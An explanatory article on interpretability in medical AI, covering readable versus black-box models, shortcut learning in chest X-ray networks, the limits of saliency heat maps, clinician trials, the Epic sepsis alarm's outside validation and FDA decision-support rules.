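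One reply to Rudin is that even a slight advantage can be worth having. Cooper and colleagues argued in 2005 that small improvements in prediction could significantly improve care for a common and costly illness like pneumonia. That is a fair point if the improvement is real, but a higher AUC on hospital patients doesn't establish that it is, since part of the advantage could come from patterns like the asthma rule.

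### How much accuracy is at stake now

Recent benchmarks mostly support Rudin on tables with meaningful columns. Many of them include the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used version of the GA2M. On a German credit dataset in *TabArena* (2025), a combination of several tuned EBMs had an AUC of 0.787, against 0.793 to 0.796 for similar combinations from three leading boosting programs, each with a margin of about 0.02. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the EBM had an average AUC of 0.9080 across 24 real datasets, and LightGBM, a boosting program, had 0.9094, which means it ranked about 14 more pairs correctly in every 10,000.

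The same benchmark included two compact readable models, which had 14 to 28 times fewer parts to read than the strongest models and an average AUC 0.006 to 0.014 lower. On these tables, then, the trade-off is mainly between large readable models, which are more accurate, and small ones, which have less to read.

According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models do worse when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination, because they add up separate effects. A GA2M can represent a danger that arises from two factors together, but not one that arises only when three are present.

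The stronger challenge to Rudin comes from tabular foundation models, a new kind of neural network trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A lender gives the model past loans with their outcomes, along with a new applicant's details, and it predicts her risk without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Two of these networks, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results, and their advantage was largest when there were few past loans or few defaults. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost.

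These networks are harder to inspect than boosted trees. A validator has no model fitted to the lender's own loans to examine, because the general network processes the lender's table again for each prediction.

Readable models can gain some of this power when a black box helps to build them. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) used tabular networks to find which inputs to combine, then put those combinations into additive models. The resulting EBM ranked ahead of XGBoost on a collection of tables with numerical outcomes. GAMformer, described in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), uses a pretrained network to draw the curves of an additive model directly.

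Readable models also take more work. Rudin accepts that they need expertise that many organisations lack. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train. The extra work seems worthwhile for a decision about who goes to hospital.

### Looking for the asthma rule inside a black box

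The pneumonia team rejected the neural network because they couldn't inspect it. Today an analyst could switch asthma from "no" to "yes" for every patient and see whether the predicted risk fell. SHAP would probably reveal the pattern too. With only 46 inputs, she could test each one in an afternoon. For tabular data, such testing is probably the best reply to Rudin's argument for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes.

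But the test is less complete than reading a GA2M. In an additive model, one graph shows the effect of asthma on every patient's predicted risk, apart from any pairwise terms that include it. In a neural network, asthma could raise the predicted risk for most patients but lower it for young people with a high fever, and an average would hide this. The analyst would have to check combinations of inputs, and 46 inputs make 15,180 groups of three.

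Repairing the network is also harder than redrawing a graph. Caruana (2017) told a conference that even a medical model with an AUC of 0.95 on test data would not be safe to use unless an expert could understand and edit it.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easy to justify for loans and hospital admissions, since it would take little effort and show whether the black box was more accurate. Either rule would have made the asthma problem easier to find, but would not have removed it, because the readable models learned it too.

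### Images and free text

All these readable models need columns that mean something by themselves, such as age or income. A single pixel in an X-ray means nothing without the pixels around it, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. A single word carries a little more meaning, but "asthma" also appears in a doctor's note that says "no history of asthma". Baesens and colleagues observe that neural networks have done very well with text, while boosted trees have long been the standard for tables of loan data.

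For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training images. To identify a bird, it might match the head and throat to those of known sparrows, then add up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. The comparisons are part of the calculation that produces the answer, but a neural network still determines what counts as similar. A doctor using one for X-rays could see that it had matched a shadow on a lung to an earlier patient's, but not which features made the two shadows match.

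## Heat maps on chest X-rays and their effect on doctors' judgement

A neural network that reads X-rays can use any pattern in the pixels that correlates with a diagnosis, including the lettering on a label. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The usual tool for finding shortcuts is the heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of an image said to have influenced the output.

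### A network that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and tested them on new images from all three. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia:

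| Training images | New images from the same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | n/a | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals was never as good at finding pneumonia as its excellent results before the Indiana test suggested. When Zech and colleagues tested it on each training hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital.

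The AUC of 0.931 comes from pooling the two hospitals' images. Radiologists' reports suggested pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images. In most pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the sick one was therefore from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so a model could rank the pair correctly just by telling the hospitals apart. A rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

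A network trained to identify which hospital a chest X-ray came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images.

To test whether networks would use this, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only where the pneumonia cases came from. With a 5% pneumonia rate at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 at those hospitals but only 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut raised the test score but made the network worse at finding pneumonia. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but this gap is too large to be chance.

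### The same fault in COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 many research groups announced networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington suspected that the networks relied on a shortcut, because of how the groups had assembled their data. The university's Allen School (2021) describes the problem as "worst-case confounding", where all the COVID-19 images come from one collection and all the others from a second. A network can then classify every image correctly by recognising which collection it came from.

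The team trained networks on data assembled the same way. The networks performed well on held-back images from the same collections, but their accuracy fell by half on images meant to represent new hospitals. Networks trained on images from a single region, which should have been safer, also did much worse on outside data. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team created and checked hundreds of models, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run.

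DeGrave thought doctors had rarely or never used such models to treat patients, because they normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

### What explanations added

In both studies, testing on outside data exposed the fault, and explanations then helped identify the cause. Heat maps of the COVID-19 networks highlighted the corners of the image, the patient's diaphragm, and the small markers that show left and right. The Washington team also used generative networks to produce altered X-rays, which can show what changes make the model more likely to classify an image as COVID-19.

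Zech and colleagues made heat maps for the network that identified hospitals. The maps highlighted a metal token that radiology staff place in the corner of the image. They show that the token can reveal the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Covering the token wouldn't have solved the problem. The team divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH images, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in equipment or image compression might leave traces across the whole image, and a heat map that highlights almost all of it doesn't help anyone identify those traces.

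Researchers noticed another shortcut at Mount Sinai only when they went through the X-rays by hand. A network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

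Outside testing can also miss a shortcut if every hospital shares it. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors treat it by inserting a tube. As in the asthma example, treatment has shaped the data, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a chest tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to find the tube. Such a network could pass a test at any hospital whose images include treated patients, but miss the condition in new emergency patients who don't have a tube yet. A heat map centred on the tube would be a useful warning of this problem, which the AUC would not reveal.

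### How Grad-CAM draws a map

The most common heat map method in medical imaging is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced. Image networks contain many pattern detectors, each of which produces a small grid showing how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last layer that still keeps track of location and combines them in four steps:

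1. For each cell of each grid, it works out how much the score for the diagnosis would rise if that cell's value rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient.
2. It averages the gradients across each grid, which gives every detector a single weight.
3. It multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the grids together.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the result to the size of the X-ray, and colours it.

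In symbols, the weight of detector k and the heat in cell (i, j) are

αₖ = (1 ÷ Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

where y is the score for the diagnosis, Aₖ(i, j) is detector k's value in that cell, and Z is the number of cells.

Suppose a pneumonia network has just three detectors and a three-by-three grid. One detector responds to cloudy patches and has a weight of 0.5. Another responds to bright metal and has a weight of 1. The third responds to sharp lung edges, a sign of health, and has a weight of −0.5.

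| Row | Cloudy patch | Metal | Sharp edge | Weighted total | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2 | 3, 0, −1 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 1, −1 | 0, 1, 0 |

The centre cell, for example, gets 0.5 × 4 = 2. The hottest cell is the top left corner, where the metal marker is, so a doctor seeing this map should be suspicious. But real detectors don't have names, so she would see a red corner and a warm patch over the lung and have to work out what the network had detected in each.

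The calculation also loses information. The sharp edges counted against pneumonia, but the last step deletes them, so the map shows only evidence for pneumonia. Averaging can also put the heat in the wrong place. Suppose the cloudy-patch detector affects the score only through the bottom middle cell, with a gradient of 4.5 there and zero in the other eight. The average is still 0.5 and the map is unchanged, so the centre looks twice as important as the bottom middle cell, although a slight change in the centre would not affect the score. This can't happen in networks that average each grid before their final step, because all the gradients in a grid are then equal.

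The maps are coarse, too. Zech and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, and their network's last grid was seven cells by seven. Each cell therefore covered a square 32 pixels wide, which could easily contain a small tumour.

### Maps that hardly depended on the model

A heat map that explains a network should change if the network changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. They then compared the new heat maps with the originals.

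Grad-CAM's maps changed, as they should, and so did those of the simplest method, which colours each pixel by its gradient. But the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed the same however much of the network the team destroyed. Guided Backpropagation alters the gradient method by discarding negative values as it works back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies its result by Grad-CAM's. Both give crisp, convincing outlines of the object in the picture, but an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any model, produced strikingly similar pictures.

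In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training, so the network could only memorise random labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. If a method produces much the same map for a network trained on real diagnoses as for one trained on random ones, the map can't explain how the network reaches a diagnosis.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the tests had a weakness. Most test pictures contain one object, so even a good map has little else to highlight. The paper used images with two objects and trained networks to rely on only one of them. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. The 2018 result therefore doesn't prove that the method is useless for every task. But a doctor usually looks at one chest at a time, which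 is closer to the original test.

Passing is weak evidence in any case. A map could change completely when the weights change and still be wrong both times.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven heat map methods against outlines drawn by two radiologists. The radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart, on a set of chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists then marked the same images to show how closely experts agree with each other.

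One of their measures was the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. If a radiologist outlines 40 squares, the heat map marks 50, and 20 squares are in both, the result is 20 ÷ 70, or 0.29. The other, the hit rate, is based only on whether the heat map's hottest point lies inside the radiologist's outline.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists', and on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. Its overlap was higher than theirs on two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid).

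The network detected support devices such as tubes and wires very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point on the Grad-CAM heat map was on the device only 35.7% of the time.

These figures measure how well the maps agree with radiologists, not how faithfully they show what the network used. If a network detects pneumonia from a marker in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map will highlight the corner and score poorly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network or the map caused the poor scores, and a doctor looking at a poor map can't tell either.

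By then, some clinics were already using heat maps to check the quality of their AI, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*. More recently, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 chest X-ray model, and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. In 9% of the maps, they saw signs that the network was focusing on irrelevant marks. The network had classified all 100 images correctly, so at least some of its correct answers may have come from the wrong part of the picture, a problem clinicians can catch only when they can see that the mark is irrelevant.

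### A map shows where, but not why

Suppose a network classifies an X-ray as showing heart failure and its heat map highlights the heart. The classification might be based on an enlarged heart, or on a pacemaker, which sits in the same part of the picture and is common in people with heart disease. The map would look the same in either case, but a doctor will probably assume that the network detected an enlarged heart.

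In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) objected that a heat map shows where the network detected something but not what it detected or why that mattered. The reader supplies a reason that makes medical sense, so the map can increase trust in the network without giving any grounds for it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, calls this effect an "illusion of interpretability" and warns that it is strongest when the map matches what the doctor expected. Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that current methods were unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, though they could be useful for studying a model's behaviour in general.

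Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept the objection for images but not for every kind of data. With an image, nobody can be sure that the network responded to the kidney a doctor sees in the highlighted area. If SHAP picks out a patient's weight and blood sugar, the doctor knows what those inputs are and can judge whether they should matter. The distinction is fair but limited. The researchers in Pittsburgh knew what "asthma" meant, but that alone didn't tell them that the asthma rule was dangerous.

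The objection is also weaker for someone who looks at many maps. A single map that highlights the heart is ambiguous, but if the highlight follows the pacemaker across 200 X-rays and disappears in patients without one, the explanation is fairly clear. Janizek made a similar point about the COVID-19 networks, which might seem sound on a handful of X-rays. A developer has time for this kind of audit, but a doctor on a ward usually doesn't.

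### Showing doctors a model that was wrong on purpose

Regulators have encouraged developers to explain their models partly so that clinicians can notice when one goes wrong. Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations have this effect in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023.

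Each clinician worked through up to nine written cases based on real patients whose lungs were suddenly failing. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinician judged how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases had no AI input, to measure the clinician's normal accuracy, the next six included an AI prediction, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague.

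A reasonably accurate model made the predictions in three of the six AI cases, and models that the team had deliberately biased made them in the other three. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one of the biased models rated patients aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia. Sjoding told Axios that another tended to find heart failure in overweight people (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023).

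The study randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see a heat map for each one. The maps for the biased models revealed their bias. The supposed pneumonia model was actually a network trained to estimate age, and its map, pictured in the University of Michigan's version of the article, highlighted the collarbones and spine instead of the lungs. The heart failure model's map highlighted body fat.

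| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

(The 73.0% is the starting accuracy of both groups together.)

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the accurate models raised it, and the maps barely helped. With the biased models, clinicians who saw maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may therefore have had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy. At the upper end of the interval, they would have prevented about two thirds of the drop in accuracy caused by the biased models.

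Most of the lost accuracy came from a fall in specificity, the share of people without a disease whom clinicians correctly clear. The biased models led clinicians to diagnose illnesses that the patients didn't have. Jabbour said she had expected people to notice such obvious faults and disregard the predictions.

The trial was an online survey of fairly young clinicians (half were 34 or younger), and their mistakes harmed no one. With real patients they might have been more careful, but also more rushed. The trial also doesn't show why the maps failed. Some clinicians may have ignored them, and others may have seen the spine highlighted without realising that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image.

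### Pricing flats with a model anyone could read

A heat map may be unfaithful as well as hard to read, so Jabbour's trial doesn't show whether a perfectly faithful explanation would have worked. Experiments from business avoid the problem of unfaithfulness because the explanation was the model itself. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people across four experiments and asked them to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that added up weighted facts.

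The model used either two facts about each flat (its floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the weight the model gave each fact, while others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were identical in every version, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the model was presented. Each person saw the facts about a flat, guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

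People who saw the weights of the model that used two facts were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it. But they didn't follow its advice more closely than people who had the black-box model that used eight facts, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

The last two flats were unusual in having more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the price, even though the weights showed that the model added a large sum for every bathroom and so gave them the information needed to spot it.

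The team suspected information overload, and the later experiments support this. When an on-screen note flagged a flat as unusual, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared. People also corrected the model better when they had to give their own price before seeing its prediction.

The participants were members of the public who were paid a flat fee online, so estate agents might have done better. Still, the result counts against one of Rudin's arguments for readable models, that users can see what a score already includes and adjust for the rest, though not against her main argument. The doctors who examined the pneumonia graphs were looking for faults before anyone used the model, and they had time to think about each curve. Spotting a fault while working through a series of cases is a different task, and a readable model may not help much with it.

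### What newer studies of clinicians found

These experiments are now several years old, and research on the subject has grown quickly. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. Almost half appeared in 2025. Heat maps and similar methods still dominated, and Grad-CAM alone was used in 20 studies.

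Of the studies that directly measured each outcome, 76% found that explanations improved understanding, 73% that they increased trust, and 68% that they improved decisions. But the median study involved ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

The better studies found less benefit from heat maps. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and got 82.5% right alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when a heat map was added to the prediction. The difference the heat map made could be due to chance. In another, researchers gave 45 emergency physicians predictions with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. A third study gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI system for breast cancer. The extra detail made the system harder to understand and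 lowered their diagnostic accuracy, which is consistent with the flat-pricing experiments.

More trust is a doubtful benefit if the model may be wrong. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting bad advice. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI's advice in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it wrong.

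### Concepts and altered images

Some newer methods try to answer Ghassemi and colleagues by saying what the network found as well as where. A concept bottleneck model first scores an X-ray for features that doctors have names for, then calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. Suppose it uses this invented formula for the log odds of pneumonia:

−2 + 4 × cloudy patch + 1 × fluid around the lung

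For one patient, the network scores the cloudy patch at 0.9 and the fluid at 0.2. The total is 1.8, which gives an 86% probability of pneumonia. A radiologist recognises the cloudy patch as a fold of skin and changes its score to 0. The total drops to −1.8 and the probability to 14%. A heat map would have highlighted the same spot but given her no way to correct the result.

Choosing the concepts and labeling training images with them takes work. A neural network still produces the concept scores, and it could learn to give "cloudy patch" a high score whenever Mount Sinai's metal token appears in the image.

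A related method, TCAV, tests an existing network for a concept the user chooses. An auditor collects X-rays with and without a metal token, finds the difference the token makes to the network's internal values, and checks whether a shift in that direction raises the pneumonia score. This tests directly for a suspected shortcut but can't find one that nobody has thought of. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which Cinà and colleagues describe as identifying the parts of a model responsible for particular behaviours, aim to reduce this dependence on guessing the shortcut in advance.

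Counterfactual explanations such as "you would have got the contract with €1,000 more income" can also be made for images. A generative network makes small changes to a patient's X-ray until the model's diagnosis changes. Clearer lungs in the new image are reassuring, but a missing corner marker points to a problem with the model. The generator may also change details that the model ignores, so a careful auditor would undo the changes one at a time and rerun the model after each.

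The evidence for these methods is promising but thin. In a randomised study of 118 people, described by Ud Din and colleagues, counterfactual images beat LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants weren't medical experts. A study of pregnancy ultrasound with 46 clinicians at six hospitals found one kind of concept-based explanation useful in 72.4% of cases. In another study, explanations that showed similar past cases raised diagnostic accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that methods based on concepts and examples have improved measured performance in several studies, while heat maps have mainly improved what clinicians think of the AI.

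The two studies in which explanations protected clinicians from bad advice were also both designed to prevent automatic agreement with the AI. One added deliberate friction to the process, and the other presented contrasting explanations, as opposing sides would in court. The flat-pricing experiments suggest a simpler approach that requires no explanation of the model. A hospital could ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's prediction.

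## The Epic sepsis alarm: a secret model that failed an outside test

In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that supplies hospitals with electronic health records, released a model to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. It was a fairly simple statistical model, unlike the networks that read X-rays, which are hard for anyone to follow. It was opaque because of commercial secrecy, the first of Burrell's three sources of opacity. In 2021 outside researchers compared its scores with what happened to patients, and could tell that it worked badly without explaining any of its outputs.

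### What the alarm did

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of treatment delay to a 4% increase in mortality, so an early warning could save lives.

Epic's software calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse or doctor if the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. The first version used penalised logistic regression, which keeps the weights on the inputs small so that the model relies less on chance patterns. Every hospital got the same weights.

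Hundreds of US hospitals installed Epic's sepsis alarm. They had Epic's own accuracy figures, an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but little independent evidence to check them against. Few hospitals were likely to produce their own, since health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

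### The test at Michigan

Andrew Wong of the University of Michigan had also led the first large outside test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 past hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, where random guessing would give 0.5.

With the threshold at 6, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. For every 1,000 stays, that works out as follows:

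| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to check 181 flagged patients to find 22 with sepsis, or about one in eight. Checking 181 patients at random would find about 12. Doctors promptly gave antibiotics to most of the 22 anyway. Only about five were treated late, and an alarm could have helped these patients most.

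### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that a higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms for doctors and nurses. It also said hospital administrators could look up the formula on their own systems. If so, Epic was hiding the model from patients and outside scientists more than from its customers.

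The point about thresholds is true, but a different threshold wouldn't fix the model. A higher one would remove some of the 159 false alarms but also miss some of the 22 patients the alarm had caught. The AUC measures performance across all thresholds, so changing the threshold wouldn't raise it.

The more serious disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). A billing code shows that a hospital charged for treating sepsis, but not when the sepsis began.

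Timing matters because the model used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a patient develops sepsis at noon. A doctor suspects it at 2 pm and orders antibiotics, and at 2.15 pm the patient's score jumps from 4 to 9. A test based on billing codes could count this as a success, since the patient had sepsis and the alarm went off. But the alarm came more than two hours after the sepsis began, when the doctor already suspected it. Wong and colleagues (2026) list the antibiotic inputs and the billing codes among the likely reasons the model did so much worse in outside tests than in Epic's own.

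### What an explanation would have shown

Anyone with the formula could have seen that ordering antibiotics raised the score. A clinician would probably have spotted the problem quickly, because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. A feature attribution beside each alert would also have revealed it, if "antibiotics ordered" kept appearing as the main reason.

A hospital would have needed a description of the data, not just the weights, to learn that Epic had trained or tested the model against billing codes. Even with both, it couldn't have known that the alarm would miss two thirds of its sepsis cases, because that also depends on the hospital's patients and threshold. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than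 chance, to 0.83. The weights were the same each time, so a hospital couldn't have predicted its own result from them.

The outside test had the opposite limitation. It showed that the model performed poorly but not why. The researchers needed to know something about the inputs and the definition of sepsis to suggest a cause. A hospital can decide whether to switch the alarm off without knowing the cause, but a developer needs to know it to repair the alarm.

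### A better model that is harder to read

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which Epic trains on each hospital's own records. It predicts sepsis by a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function at around the same time.

Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and this time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right. The first version ran silently on the same patients and scored 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better on every measure at every site, although it is much harder to understand. The improvement may not have come from the boosted trees, because Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and added local training.

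The team set each site's threshold so that the alarm would catch 60% of the sepsis cases. Its published rates give these approximate results for every 1,000 visits:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Sepsis caught | Sepsis missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 25 | 16 | 160 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 38 | 26 | 110 |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 21 | 14 | 60 |
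| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 11 | 7 | 40 |

Michigan's alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 14 and would have caught far fewer at Emory's threshold of 37. A hospital therefore still needs to run its own test, even if the alarm has done well at another hospital.

The figures also leave out patients who already met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises that its scores are unreliable at that stage. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of all sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of the total.

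The team also checked whether the new version merely repeated what doctors already suspected. Checking the list of inputs couldn't settle this, because medication is still among them. So the researchers set an earlier deadline, counting only scores that came before the first order for antibiotics, a body culture or a lactate test, all signs that a clinician suspected sepsis. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. A well-designed test can thus answer some questions about what a model relies on without anyone looking inside it.

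False alarms are still a problem. Staff who responded to every score above the threshold would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

Outside validation also has weak points. The clinical definition counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alarm can prompt a doctor to do both, which may cause the patient to be counted as a sepsis case and make the alarm look correct. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which suggests this didn't happen much. But the definition misses anyone whose sepsis was never treated, and the study didn't measure whether the alarm saved lives.

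By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

### When decision support escapes regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. A law called the 21st Century Cures Act exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets all four of these criteria, set out in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

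- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The requirement for independent review makes opacity a legal matter. Software that a doctor would have to take on trust counts as a medical device, but if she can check the basis for its recommendations herself, its maker may not need the FDA's permission to sell it.

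The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends ways to meet this requirement. The maker should state what the software is for, which patients it suits and what inputs it needs. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, what data they used and what results they got. The output should include relevant facts about the individual patient, such as missing test results. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary.

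None of this requires an inherently interpretable model. The guidance lists machine learning among the methods a maker might describe. One of its examples is software, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests what to do after a mammogram. The software fails because the maker doesn't properly disclose the inputs, doesn't show that the test data were independent of the training data, and doesn't tell the doctor which variables most influenced the recommendation. A boosted model could presumably pass if its maker supplied all three, even if the list of variables came from a post hoc method such as SHAP.

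No description of the software is enough if the decision is urgent, because the doctor won't have time to review it. The FDA also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from facts such as blood pressure and smoking history can escape regulation in practice, but it remains a device if it predicts that risk over the next 24 hours. The FDA specifically says in its guidance that a sepsis alarm is a device.

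The FDA applied a similar rule before 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has mainly moved the limit on urgent decisions from the criterion about recommendations to the criterion about independent review. The FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", a term that the National Law Review warns could cover many health care settings.

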